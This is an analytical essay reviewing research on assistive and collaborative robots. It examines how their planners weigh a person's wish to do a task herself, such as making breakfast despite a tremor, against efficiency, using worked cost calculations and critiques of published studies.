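Suppose she says nothing and reaches for the butter knife. This is good evidence that she means to butter the toast herself, though she might only be moving the knife out of the way. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) describes several systems that infer a person's goal from her first few actions and then plan towards that goal themselves. Such a robot could correctly conclude from the reach that she wants buttered toast, then butter it for her, overlooking the evidence that she wants to do it herself.

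Suppose her hand stops above the toast. She may be stuck, resting until the tremor eases, or choosing between jam and honey. The software that Wilson and colleagues describe plans the rest of the task and counts the remaining steps. If the count falls, she is making progress, and if it stays the same or rises, she may need help. They warn that she may also just be thinking, so the robot needs other cues. The count can also mislead if she changes her mind, because putting the jam back to get the honey makes the plan longer although nothing has gone wrong.

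Her gaze is another cue. If she looks away from the task, she may be thinking, but if she looks at the robot, she may want something from it. If she looks back and forth between the robot and her work, she probably wants to know whether she has done it right. Wilson's Assist software combines gaze and speech to place a person on a five-level scale of need. At the lowest level she is absorbed in the task, at the second she hesitates, and at the third she checks her work. At the fourth she is looking for information, perhaps by herself, and at the fifth she turns to the robot for it. The fourth level is a problem for a robot that gives more help as need rises, because that may be when she is trying hardest to manage alone.

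Pauses are also very common. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025), 20 people built a 3D puzzle with a robot arm that fetched some of the pieces. On average, they spent 19.5% of the time pausing or looking around in ways that might have meant they needed help, and only 3.6% in the stage where they asked for it aloud. A robot that stepped in at every pause would have been interrupting for about a fifth of the task. Because the researchers had hidden a piece to make everyone need help at some point, a pause during an ordinary breakfast is probably even weaker evidence of need.

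Designers can make a detector cautious about reporting that a person needs help. *Supporting User Autonomy with Multimodal Fusion* (2020) presents four models for the pill-sorting task with high precision and low recall, meaning they are usually right when they report a need for help but miss many cases. Suppose a woman needs help 20 times, and the detector reports a need seven times and is right six times. Its precision is 86% and its recall is 30%. Such a detector suits a robot whose user can easily ask for help, because its usual mistake is to leave her alone when she needs it. But even a perfect detector of need might report a need when she wants to solve the problem herself.

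Past habits are plentiful, but they don't show whether a person wants to do a task. The robot in Patel and Chernova's study learns from a log of moved objects, with entries such as milk going from the fridge to the table at 8:20. The log can show that a woman makes breakfast every day, but not whether she enjoys it or has nobody to do it for her. Robots of this kind predict what a person will do next so that they can do it first, and a regular habit like hers is easier to predict and therefore easier to take over.

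Once the robot starts acting, it also changes the record of what the person does. After a month, the log records the robot laying the table and a woman sitting down at it. Patel and Chernova's robot estimates whether she accepts its actions from how often she builds on them instead of undoing them. But she may eat the toast it made because it is there and she doesn't want to waste it, even if she would rather have made it herself.

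Silence is the least reliable evidence of whether a person wants to do a task, yet a robot that announces its next action and proceeds unless she objects relies on it completely. Two of San Martin and colleagues' 20 participants never asked for help, even though a piece was missing. Participants waited an average of 2.1 minutes between realizing they needed help and asking for it. If people stay silent that long when they need something, they may also stay silent when a robot is about to do something they don't want.

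How much the robot can learn from silence depends on how long it waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance the woman wants to butter the toast herself. The robot says it will butter the toast unless she objects. If she doesn't want to do it, she stays silent 95% of the time. If she does, she needs time to speak, so there is a 40% chance she is still silent after five seconds and a 10% chance after 20 seconds.

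After five seconds of silence, the probability that she wants to do it is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

After 20 seconds, the same calculation with 0.1 in place of 0.4 gives about 0.095. So her silence is much better evidence if the robot has given her time to speak.

### Acting, waiting or asking

The robot will rarely be certain, so it also has to consider how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that she wants to do the task. For illustration, we rate the harm as 10 if the robot takes over a task she wanted to do, 4 if it leaves undone a task she didn't want to do, and 1 if it asks, because asking interrupts her. We assume that she answers truthfully and that the robot does what she says.

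Acting then has an expected loss of 10p, and waiting has an expected loss of 4(1 − p). Asking has a loss of 1, so it is better than acting when p is above 0.1 and better than waiting when p is below 0.75.

| Probability that she wants to do it | Cost of acting | Cost of waiting | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Act |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 1 | Ask |
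| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 1 | Wait |

After five seconds of silence, when p was 0.30, the robot should ask her. After 20 seconds, when p was 0.095, it should butter the toast, although the choice is close.

The harm from each mistake matters as much as the probability, and it differs between people. For the man who spends an hour on his shirt and would rather be at work, an undone task might rate 10 for harm and an unwanted takeover 4. His robot should act when p is below 0.25 and wait only when p is above 0.9.

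Now suppose that the woman takes the question as a slight, because it suggests that she can't butter toast, and that asking therefore has a cost of 3. Then the robot should never ask. It should act when p is below 4/14, or about 0.29, and wait when p is above that. At 4/14, acting and waiting each have an expected cost of about 2.86, which is already less than 3, and at any other value of p one of them has an even lower expected cost.

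This calculation underrates waiting because it treats it as a final decision. If the robot waits for half a minute, she may pick up the knife or push the plate away, and the robot would learn something from either. She can also still ask for help, whereas buttering the toast can't be undone. A short wait is therefore often better than asking immediately, but a long wait is riskier because some people will stay stuck and say nothing.

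If the robot asks before each of ten steps, the questions add up to a loss of 10, the same as for taking over a task she wanted to do. It would do better to ask once about the whole breakfast, or on Sunday about the week ahead. But then it would treat her answer as a standing instruction, which may be out of date by Thursday.

### Is it harmless to ask?

Two experiments in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) cast some doubt on the view, often held by designers, that asking is the polite solution because the person can always say no. The experiments concern AI assistants at work, not robots, and participants only read about the help and imagined getting it.

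In the experiment that compared offering help with giving it unasked, 571 American workers imagined preparing a presentation with an AI tool in PowerPoint. In one version they asked the tool for help, in another it offered help and waited for permission, and in a third it sent them a draft without asking. They then rated how much the help threatened their view of themselves, including whether the helper made them question their competence. The average rating was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the unrequested draft. Both kinds of unrequested help were significantly more threatening than requested help, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

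The effect was small, since the type of help explained only about 2% of the variation in the answers. Permission also wasn't the only difference between the versions, because the offer asked people to upload their data, while the draft arrived finished. Colleagues may judge a person's competence by her presentation, while people usually aren't judged on how they make toast, although someone might be if her family has started to worry about her hands.

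The experiment's most important limitation for assistive robots is that it measured a threat to people's self-image, not the loss of something they wanted to do. A question may threaten the woman's self-image as much as toast prepared without asking, but after the question she still has plain bread and a knife and can do the task herself.

If the slight comes from the robot starting something unasked, it should count against acting as well as asking. Suppose it adds 2 to the penalty for each. The penalties are then 10p + 2 for acting, 3 for asking, and still 4(1 − p) for waiting. Asking is now best when p is between 0.1 and 0.25, and waiting is best above that. So if Harari and Amir's result holds for robots, the robot should still ask when it is fairly sure that she doesn't want the task, but it should wait much more often, starting at a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.75.

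A robot that waits relies on people to ask for help, and the evidence conflicts on how easy they find that. In Harari and Amir's other experiment, 761 workers found help they had requested more threatening when it came from ChatGPT than from a colleague (2.37 against 1.83). But San Martin and colleagues' participants expected a robot to be easier to ask than a person. Twelve of the 20 felt some barrier to asking a person for help, mostly because they feared being a nuisance or looking incapable, while 17 said they would have no such trouble with a robot. One said they would ask a robot "much sooner and more often".

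However, none of them had help from a robot. The helper was a person outside the room who could not see them and answered only when they said "need help". The tasks may also explain some of the difference, because few people take much pride in solving a puzzle a researcher has handed them, so they lose little by admitting they are stuck.

The same participants had mixed views about a robot that helped without being asked. Eleven liked the idea, but nine worried about help that came too promptly and five about help that never stopped. One pointed out that an experienced worker would want the robot to wait longer. Seven preferred hints to complete help. Five of them wanted the robot to point out the piece they needed, and the other two wanted only general hints, such as being told that they were going wrong. Hints are promising for someone who wants to make her own breakfast, because she would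 still do the work herself.

San Martin and colleagues suggest that a robot could show a light when it has noticed that someone may need help. The person could carry on without answering, so a light might bother them less than a spoken question. Wording might also help. "Shall I do that for you?" implies that the person is failing, which "Are you making the toast today, or shall I?" doesn't. Łukasik and colleagues similarly point out that an older person may hear reminders as orders. Nobody in these studies tested whether a light or a better question would make people feel less slighted.

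### Helping a little at a time

A robot can give graded help, as Wilson's Assist software does with its four levels, from encouragement to pointing. A robot with arms can add steps before and after these. It first waits to see whether the woman making breakfast manages alone. If pointing to the butter doesn't help, it might take the lid off for her, and it makes the whole breakfast only if she is still stuck after that.

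As soon as the person resumes the task, the robot should go back to waiting. Graded help also lets the robot learn what she wants. If she takes the hint and carries on, the robot has lost little by not doing more. If she says, "Oh, you do it," the robot learns that she wants it to take over, which it could not tell from her pause.

The most explicit attempt to calculate this is *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots*, a short paper by Jason Wilson and Linda Tickle-Degnen in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018). It models only one part of dignity, the person's autonomy. The model rates both the robot's assistance and the person's need for it on a nine-level scale from occupational therapy, which runs from verbal support to complete assistance. The robot estimates the person's need from her progress, the time since she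 last made any, signals such as a request or a confused look, and how much help she needed a moment ago.

The robot then chooses the action whose level of assistance is closest to the person's need. When someone sorting pills makes a first mistake, the robot might estimate her need at 2 and say, "I think you made a mistake." If she hesitates and looks at the robot, it might raise the estimate to 3 and suggest moving the blue pill on Tuesday.

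The printed formula for this choice contains a slip. It tells the robot to minimize need minus assistance, without taking the absolute value. A robot that followed it literally would always choose the most help available, because that makes the result as negative as possible. The text makes clear that Wilson and Tickle-Degnen meant the size of the difference, and they include the absolute value in their estimate of autonomy:

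autonomy = (c − |need − assistance|) / c

Here c is the largest possible difference between need and assistance. If both run from 1 to 9, c is 8. A person who needs level 2 and gets level 2 scores 1, the maximum. If she gets level 3, she scores 0.875. If she gets level 9, where the robot does everything, she scores 0.125.

The formula makes the important allowance that too little help can also reduce a person's autonomy, but it leaves out what the person wants. Suppose the jam lid is so stiff that the woman needs physical help at level 6, but she has told the robot that she wants no more than a level 2 comment while she works on it. The formula scores her autonomy at a perfect 1 if the robot opens the jar anyway, and at 0.5 if it does as she asked.

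In 2019, Wilson and colleagues planned a second model that would partly fix this by inferring whether the person intends to do the task at all. If someone takes no action, the robot could compare the situation with an earlier one in which a person did nothing because he didn't want to sort his pills. Depending on its purpose, the robot might then do the task itself. This comes closer to detecting whether the person wants to do the task, although doing nothing is a form of silence and has the same weaknesses.

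These models had little testing. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen call theirs "first steps" and report no trial with users. In the same year, *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task* (Wilson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reported a study in which 31 students evaluated a physical and a virtual prototype. Students who greeted the robot experienced the emotion of the interaction differently from those who didn't, but this is little evidence about whether matched help protects autonomy. The 2019 paper presents that claim as a hypothesis for later work. The researchers had evidence that gaze can indicate need, but they were still developing a 94-item survey to measure how autonomous people feel while receiving help.

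Evidence from other graded-help robots is also hard to interpret, because a person often made the decisions. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), which describes a robot that gives people with dementia graded help with medicines, notes that an operator controlled some earlier robots remotely. People with dementia and their caregivers accepted one of these robots, but that may only show that a human operator can judge when to help.

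Graded help also has a problem when the person doesn't respond. If the woman ignores a hint, she may not have understood it, or she may want the robot to be quiet. A robot that does more after every unanswered hint could gradually take over the breakfast. It needs a way to stop, so if she says "I'm fine," it should go back to waiting for the rest of the morning.

### Robots that act without being asked

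Some researchers want robots to be less cautious and take more initiative. Patel and Chernova argue that having to give instructions is itself a burden. They cite research in which people preferred a robot that learned their habits by watching to one that needed constant instructions, and studies of domestic work in which the ideal helper notices what needs doing and does it.

Patel and Chernova's framework has three levels. A reactive robot knows the person's goal and how she will pursue it. A collaborative robot knows her goal but has to predict her next steps. A robot at the highest level gets no goal and has to decide what needs doing. Patel and Chernova judge a robot by comparing what happens when it helps with what would have happened without it. It does well if the person achieves more of what she values, or achieves the same with less burden on herself.

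In principle, the framework can account for the woman's wish, because the cost of an action can depend on whether she enjoys it and prefers to do it. If she enjoys spreading butter, that action could have a negative cost, and a robot that did it for her would leave her worse off.

The evaluation is much simpler. It simulates three households in which a robot moves everyday objects such as bowls and milk. It assumes that every action takes the person the same effort, plus extra when the robot has put something in an unexpected place. If the robot makes a move that she would have made, the evaluation counts her effort as saved. It counts against the robot if she has to undo its work or fetch an object from the wrong place.

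Two earlier methods had done well on recordings of human behavior, which don't change when the robot makes a mistake. In the simulation, where a language model decided how the person would react, one saved her almost no work, and the other made so many mistakes that it more than doubled her work. Patel and Chernova's method saved 17.7% of her actions, or 30.8% when a fixed script controlled her reactions instead.

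But unwanted help counts as a failure only if the robot also gets something wrong, such as the place or the timing. If it correctly predicts that the woman is about to put her bowl on the table and does it first, it scores a success whether or not she wanted to do it herself. The simulated person also never wants to lay her own table. When the robot's move matches her next planned move for that object, the program doesn't call the language model, so she can't object. In other cases, the model can leave the object, put it back or move it where she needs it, but its instructions are to minimize her effort.

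Suppose a person's breakfast involves moving ten objects, and she enjoys moving four of them. A robot that moved all ten correctly would save her 100% of the actions, the best possible result by that measure. Now suppose she gains 1 point whenever the robot moves an object she doesn't enjoy moving, and loses 1 point whenever it moves one she does. She would gain 2 points (6 − 4) if the robot moved all ten objects, and 6 if it left her the four she enjoys moving.

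Patel and Chernova acknowledge that uniform costs are a simplification and list learning what a person prefers to do as an unsolved problem. In a real home, their robot might learn some of this anyway. If the woman put the bowl back in the cupboard every morning, the robot's estimate of her acceptance would fall, and it would gradually leave the bowl alone. But she would have to undo the robot's work to show that she objected. That would be tiring, and some work, such as buttering toast, can't be undone.

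Researchers could improve the evaluation by giving each simulated person a few tasks that she wants to do herself, and counting an error whenever the robot does one of them first. They would have to find out from real people which tasks those are, because a log of who moved the bowl doesn't show who wanted to move it.

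## How can that wish be weighed against efficiency?

Once the robot has recorded that the woman with the tremor wants to make her own breakfast, its planner still has to compare her wish with the time the robot could save. The robot takes four minutes and she takes ten, so if time is the only other factor, the penalty for taking over must exceed six minutes before the planner leaves breakfast to her. With a penalty of five minutes, the robot's total is nine minutes against her ten, and the planner still assigns breakfast to the robot.

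The threshold is higher if she and the robot can work at the same time. In the breakfast of ten equal steps, each step takes her a minute and the robot 24 seconds. Suppose the penalty applies to every step the robot does. If they take turns, the robot saves 0.6 minutes per step, so any larger penalty leaves her the whole breakfast. If they work at the same time, each step the robot does while she is busy with another saves a full minute, so the penalty must exceed one minute per step, or ten minutes for the whole breakfast. If a designer tested a total penalty of seven minutes with the two taking turns, the robot would leave her every step, but it would start taking steps from her when they worked at the same time.

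### Effort she wants to make

Many planners also count the person's effort, usually as the time she spends working. If each of her minutes counts double, her breakfast counts as 20 and the robot's still counts as 4, so the penalty must exceed 16. MICoBot, a household planner, weights human time ten times as heavily as the robot's, which raises the threshold to 96.

A designer could simply choose a bigger penalty, but a penalty that works on an ordinary morning may fail on a slightly slower one. Suppose the designer sets it one minute above the threshold:

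| Weight of her minutes | Cost of her breakfast | Penalty must exceed | Penalty chosen | Longest breakfast she can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 11 minutes |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 17 | 10.5 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 96 | 97 | 10.1 minutes |

In the last row, the planner gives the task to the robot if her tremor slows her down by more than six seconds. She wants to make breakfast as much as before, but the planner counts each extra second she takes against leaving the task to her.

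The underlying mistake is to count all her effort as a burden, when only some of it is. Suppose slicing the bread takes her four minutes and the robot half a minute, spreading butter and jam takes her three and the robot one and a half, opening the jar takes her two and the robot one, and pouring the tea takes either of them one. She hates opening the jar and likes the rest. A better objective would count her time double for the jar, because that effort is unwelcome, and once for the other steps. The robot would then open the jar without any special rule. To leave her the other steps, the penalty would only have to exceed the time the robot could save on them, which is 3.5 minutes for slicing, 1.5 for spreading and nothing for the tea. If all her time counted double, the penalty would have to exceed 7.5, 4.5 and 1 instead.

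Extra time matters only if the delay bothers someone. If nobody is waiting and the person is in no hurry, there is no reason to save six minutes, and a very small penalty for taking over her task is enough to make the planner leave it to her. A designer should therefore separate three things that planners often combine: how long people wait, how much unwanted work the person does, and how much work the robot takes from her that she wanted to do.

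### A weighted sum

The simplest way to combine such things is to convert each into the same unit and add them up. Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues, in *Task Selection and Planning in Human-Robot Collaborative Processes*, describe a planner of this kind for a person and a robot who place colored blocks in a set pattern. Each of them can choose blocks for themselves and also assign blocks to the other. The robot estimates how much the person prefers to follow its lead, p_f, and how prone she is to mistakes, p_e, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For each block, it compares two costs:

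cost of assigning it to the person = t_h·p_f + c_f·(1 − p_f)

cost of doing it itself = t_r + c_e·p_e + c_h·x

Here t_h and t_r are the times the person and the robot need. The penalty c_f applies when the robot gives orders to someone who prefers to lead, and c_e applies when it fails to direct someone who makes mistakes. The last term applies only when x is 1, which means the robot has already put that block on the person's tray.

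The planner accounts for whether the woman likes to lead or follow, but not for her wish to make breakfast herself. Suppose c_f is worth 15 minutes and she never makes mistakes. The cost of assigning breakfast to her is 10 if she likes to follow (p_f = 1) and 15 if she likes to lead (p_f = 0). The robot's own cost is 4 in both cases, so the more she likes to lead, the stronger the case for the robot to make breakfast. This is reasonable when the task involves twenty blocks, because a person who likes to lead can pick up any block she wants and objects only to being told which. But here there is only one breakfast, and the woman objects to the robot making it.

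To protect a wanted task, a designer would have to put the penalty on the other line:

cost of the robot doing it = t_r + c_w·w

where w is the probability that she wants the task and c_w is the penalty for taking it over. If the robot is 90% sure that she wants to make breakfast, c_w must exceed 6/0.9, or about 6.7 minutes. If it is only 50% sure, c_w must exceed 12.

The planner also totals the person's costs and the robot's costs separately, then makes the larger total as small as possible. This spreads the work evenly, which is good if both would rather do less but works badly for someone who doesn't think of the task as a burden. With the ten-step breakfast, the planner can reduce her total from ten minutes to nine by giving the robot one step. To prevent this, the penalty on that single step must exceed 9.6 minutes, so that the robot's total rises above ten.

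Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues tested the planner on simulated people, with ten runs for each type. These are the averages for a simulated person who mostly prefers to lead, with the planner either adapting to her or ignoring both her preference and her mistakes:

| Her probability of error | Blocks the robot assigned to her, adapting | Blocks assigned, ignoring | Robot's total time, adapting | Robot's total time, ignoring |
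|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 149 s | 141 s |
| 0.4 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 161 s | 149 s |
| 0.8 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 172 s | 200 s |

Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues conclude that adapting greatly improves the team's performance, but in this table that is true only for the person who makes the most mistakes. With the more accurate people, the task took 6% to 8% longer when the robot respected their preference. The exact figures may not mean much with only ten runs each, but one would expect a small delay. The robot also gave more orders to people who made more mistakes, even though they liked leading just as much. In a kitchen, the woman would get more instructions on the mornings when her hands are worst.

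In *Adapting to Human Preferences to Lead or Follow in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues (2023) then ran the planner on a real robot while an experimenter acted out different kinds of user. The robot leads by default and lets the person lead only if she wants to and performs well enough. They justify this by the needs of industry, where a robot has to be worth its cost. That reason doesn't apply to a robot in someone's own kitchen, where the person should lead by default.

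Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Leading or Following Preferences*, tested the planner with 58 people recruited at their university and analyzed the data from 48, with an average age of 24. Participants had 45 seconds to memorize a pattern of colored blocks, then filled twenty spots with the help of a sheet that showed only part of the pattern. They did this once alone and three times with the robot, which was slower than they were but remembered the pattern and corrected their mistakes.

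Participants trusted the robot more as the session went on. They also found the work less mentally demanding and less frustrating with the robot than alone. But everyone worked alone first, when the task was new, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The study also had no robot that ignored people's preferences to compare with this one, so it shows that people liked working with this robot, but not whether they did because it took their preferences into account.

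In interviews, 37 of the 48 participants leaned toward leading and seven toward following. Many wanted to place more blocks themselves, but mainly because the robot was slow, and some said they would hand over more in a longer or more tiring task. The most relevant participant here fitted neither group. He wanted to do his own tasks, so he never gave the robot a block and placed every block it gave him. A scale from leading to following can't describe him, or a woman who wants to make her own toast but doesn't want to give orders.

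The controls were also unequal, since the robot could reject a task in one action, while participants had to accept it and then return it. The researchers chose this design because they wanted the robot to be able to take back the lead. *To Lead or to Follow?* (2024), a companion paper about the planner, lists people's preferences as one of three aims, alongside team performance and a good impression of the robot. If the woman's preference is to count for much at breakfast, refusing a task should be at least as easy for her as for the robot.

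### Multiplied costs

Weighted sums need someone to decide how many minutes a wish is worth. Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, avoid this by multiplying costs instead of adding them. Their system never assigns anything to the person. She does whatever she likes, and the robot picks its own next task from what is left. She can say what she wants in ordinary words, and a language model turns this into a number for each task: 100 if she wants to do it herself, 0.01 if she wants the robot to do it, and 1 if she has expressed no preference. The robot then calculates

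cost = preference × history × availability × distance

The history factor is 1 for a task that nobody has done, 0 for one that is finished or that the robot has started, and 0.001 for one that the person has done incorrectly. Availability is 0 if the robot can't do the task, if an earlier step is missing, or if the person is handling an object involved in the task. Otherwise it is 1. The distance factor is at most 1 and gets smaller as the object gets farther from the person's hand, so the robot tends to take what the person can't easily reach.

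The robot starts the task with the lowest cost above zero and never does a task with a cost of zero. Suppose that the woman wants to make the toast, has told the robot to wash last night's pan and hasn't mentioned the tea. The bread is half a meter from her hand, the kettle one meter and the pan two. Then the costs are:

| Task | Preference | Distance factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the pan | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
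| Pour the tea | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Make the toast | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The robot washes the pan, then pours the tea, which gives her time to make the toast. Merlo and colleagues chose multiplication because it needs no tuning of weights, users can see what each factor does, and a zero works as an absolute ban. The formula also benefits the woman because it includes neither her speed nor the robot's, so a faster arm would not move the toast up the list.

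But the numbers only put tasks in order. A preference of 100 means "do this later," which is weaker than "leave this to me." Because of this difference, the formula has two consequences that Merlo and colleagues don't discuss.

First, the robot may hurry to redo a task that she wanted to do. Suppose she makes the toast and the robot judges it wrong, perhaps because the jam is thicker at one corner than in its reference example. If we ignore distance, the cost of the toast falls from 100 to 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. A neutral task has a cost of 1, so the robot will correct her toast before it pours the tea. Only tasks she has explicitly handed over, at 0.01, still come first. The preference number would have to be more than 1,000 to keep her toast behind the neutral tasks after a mistake.

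Merlo and colleagues wanted the robot to correct mistakes quickly. In a pilot test, an expert user put one foot of a puzzle figure in the wrong place, and the robot immediately moved it. This makes sense in a factory, where a misplaced part can spoil the product, but not when someone has spread jam a certain way on purpose.

Second, the robot will take over a task she wants if she doesn't get to it soon enough. Once the pan is clean and the tea is poured, the toast is the only task left. Its cost of 100 is now the lowest above zero, and the robot has no option to stand still, so it makes the toast. It would hold back while she was handling the bread, but if she sat down for a minute to rest her hands, it would start.

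The distance factor can cause a smaller problem of the same kind. On a tabletop, distances rarely differ by a factor of 100, so preferences decide the order. In a house, her hand might be five centimeters from the kettle and more than five meters from the bread in the pantry. The cost function would then give the toast a slightly lower value than the tea, so the robot would make the toast first.

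A designer could fix all three problems by using 0 instead of 100 for tasks that a person wants to keep. Any number multiplied by 0 is 0, so neither a mistake nor a long walk to the pantry could override her wish. The robot would still need a way to notice when she changed her mind, but she could tell it.

The system can also lose or delay the woman's requests. If the language model returns an invalid number, the software sets every preference to 1, as if she had said nothing. It would be safer for her if the software kept the last valid set. A request she makes while the robot is busy takes effect only when it chooses its next task, so if she says "leave the bread" while it is slicing, it will finish slicing.

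Merlo and colleagues tested the system with 14 students and staff members at their institute, whose average age was 29. Participants assembled two figures from 14 puzzle pieces with a robot arm. In one condition, they could place any piece they liked and tell the robot what to do. In the other, the computer told both them and the robot which piece to place next. Twelve preferred the first condition, one preferred the second and one liked both equally. In the first condition, participants felt less frustrated and less forced to do particular things, and the teams finished sooner.

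These results are encouraging but give little evidence of whether the preference numbers helped. In the baseline condition, participants had every move dictated to them, so they may have preferred the other condition just because they could move freely. The researchers would have needed a third condition in which people could move freely but the robot ignored their requests. The cameras also could not track all 14 pieces fast enough, so an experimenter had to identify the participants' actions. An assistive robot would have to do this itself, in a messier setting. The participants were young adults at a research institute, not people who need help with everyday tasks.

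The speed result also depends on whether the person or the robot is slower. When the computer gave everyone seven pieces, the robot's speed determined how long the task took. Participants who could choose placed 8.7 pieces on average, which left fewer for the robot, so granting their wishes also saved time. The woman, however, is slower than her robot, so granting her wish takes more time.

### A constraint

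A planner can also treat the wish as a rule. In Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, the planner does both: it has a weight for human effort and it takes rules from conversation. Their system, MICoBot, runs on a robot with one arm and wheels. Person and robot can each propose who does what, and each can refuse. For every way of dividing up the remaining steps, the planner adds up

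(α / p) × her time, for each step she would do

the robot's time, for each step it would do

and picks the division with the lowest total that breaks none of the rules she has given it. (The published formula maximizes the negative of this sum.) The human-effort factor α sets how much more her time counts than the robot's, and Yu and colleagues set it to 10 in their trials with people. The probability p is the planner's estimate, from the conversation so far, that she will agree to do the step if the robot asks. The robot's time includes a large charge for the possibility that it will fail, so the planner gives difficult steps to the person.

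Without a rule, the job of making breakfast would go to the robot by a wide margin, because the formula counts the woman's ten minutes as 100 against the robot's 4, even if she is certain to agree. If there is only a 50% chance that she will agree, her time counts as 200. That makes sense for someone who would rather not help, but the formula can't represent someone who would rather do the task, because it includes only willingness to help. Since p can't be higher than 1, a minute of her work always counts as at least ten minutes of the robot's, however eager she is.

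A rule solves this without anyone having to decide how many minutes her wish is worth. If she says, "I'll make the toast," the software turns her words into a constraint, and the planner considers only the divisions of work in which she makes it, even though the penalty is 100 for her and would be 4 for the robot. The effort factor still applies to everything else, so the robot will take the pan and the tea if it can.

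But constraints can conflict with each other or with what the robot can do. When no division of the work satisfies all of them, MICoBot drops the most recent one and searches again, then drops the next most recent if necessary. It also explains to the person what it can't do. This often works well. Suppose the woman says, "I'll make the toast," and then, "You open the jar," but the robot can't open jars. The planner drops the second constraint, the robot explains the problem, and she still makes the toast.

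Now suppose she says the same two things in the opposite order. No plan satisfies both rules, so the planner drops the newest one, which is now the rule about the toast. The rule about the jar still can't be satisfied, so the planner drops that too. If we take the description literally, both rules are now gone, and the planner assigns the toast to the robot because of the effort factor. Yu and colleagues don't report such a case, and their software may avoid it. But recency is a poor guide to importance, and whether the planner keeps her rule about the toast should not depend on when she mentioned the jar. A better planner would find the rules that conflict and ask her which one to drop.

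A rule also protects her only if the software interprets it correctly. Yu and colleagues checked 59 of the short programs that the language model wrote to turn conversation into plans, and six were wrong. When the model repeatedly writes a program that won't run, MICoBot discards the last thing the person said and tries again. If she had just said "I'll make the toast," the new plan won't account for her wish. A robot could reduce this risk by repeating the rule back to her.

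In the user study, 18 people each did one of three household jobs with a robot: pouring a package of food into a bowl, assembling a toy car or packing a gift box. Each person worked once with MICoBot and once with a robot whose language model divided the work without MICoBot's estimates of what the robot could do. Teams finished the whole job in 78% of trials with MICoBot and 28% with the other robot, and 78% of participants preferred MICoBot.

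People did about 40% of the steps with MICoBot and 18% with the other robot, yet they were more satisfied with MICoBot, rating it 3.6 out of 5 against 2.6. They probably liked it better because it got the job done, whereas the other robot kept assigning itself steps it couldn't do, so most of its jobs failed. The result shows that it can be wrong to design a planner on the assumption that people are happier when they do less, though it isn't evidence that they enjoyed the extra work.

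The researchers had asked participants to imagine being busy at home with their own work, and let them bring some along. In that situation, it is reasonable to treat their effort as something to reduce. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who want to keep a step. It measured success, effort and satisfaction, but not how often people claimed a step for themselves or whether they got to do it. Much of the conversation instead involved the robot persuading people to do steps it couldn't manage. They agreed to 55% of its requests at first and to 86% after some negotiation.

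Yu and colleagues acknowledge that effort needs a better definition than time. Their estimate is crude even as a measure of time. A language model estimates how long a step takes a person, and the planner adds walking time at 1.4 meters per second. Both times would be too short for a woman with a tremor who walks slowly. Correcting them would make matters worse for her unless she had given the robot a rule, because the planner would then count making her own breakfast as even more effort.

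### Setting the weight

The person whose wish the penalty represents should set its size. She doesn't need to know how a planner works, because the robot or whoever installs it can ask, "How much longer can breakfast take before you'd rather have me make it?" If she says 15 minutes, the penalty is 15 minutes. This works only if the planner doesn't also count her effort. If it counts her minutes double, a penalty of 15 is less than the 16 needed to leave breakfast to her, and the robot will make it even though that saves only six minutes.

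People are not always good at predicting what they will want, so the robot might learn from her choices how much time she would give up to do the task herself. It could vary the time it offers to save, as in the experiment suggested earlier. If she turns down an offer to save six minutes but accepts one to save twenty, it might offer to save thirteen next and narrow the range from there. It shouldn't treat any single answer as final.

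Merlo and colleagues describe an earlier system that learned in this way. It showed people a proposed division of work in an augmented-reality display and updated its estimate of their preferences each time they accepted or rejected a proposal. Merlo and colleagues object that constant confirmation interrupts the work and becomes tedious, and that people could only answer proposals, not take the initiative. A breakfast robot could learn from fewer questions if it also counted the times she handed over a task without being asked.

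The starting value matters because people may never change it. Collier and colleagues' participants mostly left their dial near where it started. In Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues' simulation, the robot's starting estimate was that the person would probably follow, with only about a 6% probability on the lower half of the scale, where people prefer to lead. The robot could correct this estimate from people's behavior, but most participants in the later study preferred to lead. An assistive robot should start with a high penalty and lower it when the person hands tasks over. If the penalty is too high, they can still ask for help.

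She may find it easier to choose between breakfasts than to choose a number. The robot can work out how long each way of sharing the work would take and show her the results. With the times given earlier, and if only one of them works at a time, some of her options would be:

| She does | Breakfast takes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 minutes |
| The tea | 4 minutes |
| The tea and the spreading | 5.5 minutes |
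| The tea, the spreading and the jar | 6.5 minutes |
| The tea, the spreading and the slicing | 9 minutes |
| Everything | 10 minutes |

Engineers call this a trade-off curve when they draw it as a graph. She can use it to see things that a single penalty would hide. Pouring the tea herself adds no time, so the robot has no reason to do it unless she wants it to. The slicing accounts for 3.5 of the six extra minutes. If the part she loves is spreading the jam to the edge, she can keep that and the tea and have breakfast only a minute and a half later than the robot would have it ready. If she chooses nine minutes over 5.5, the robot learns that the slicing is worth at least 3.5 minutes to her.

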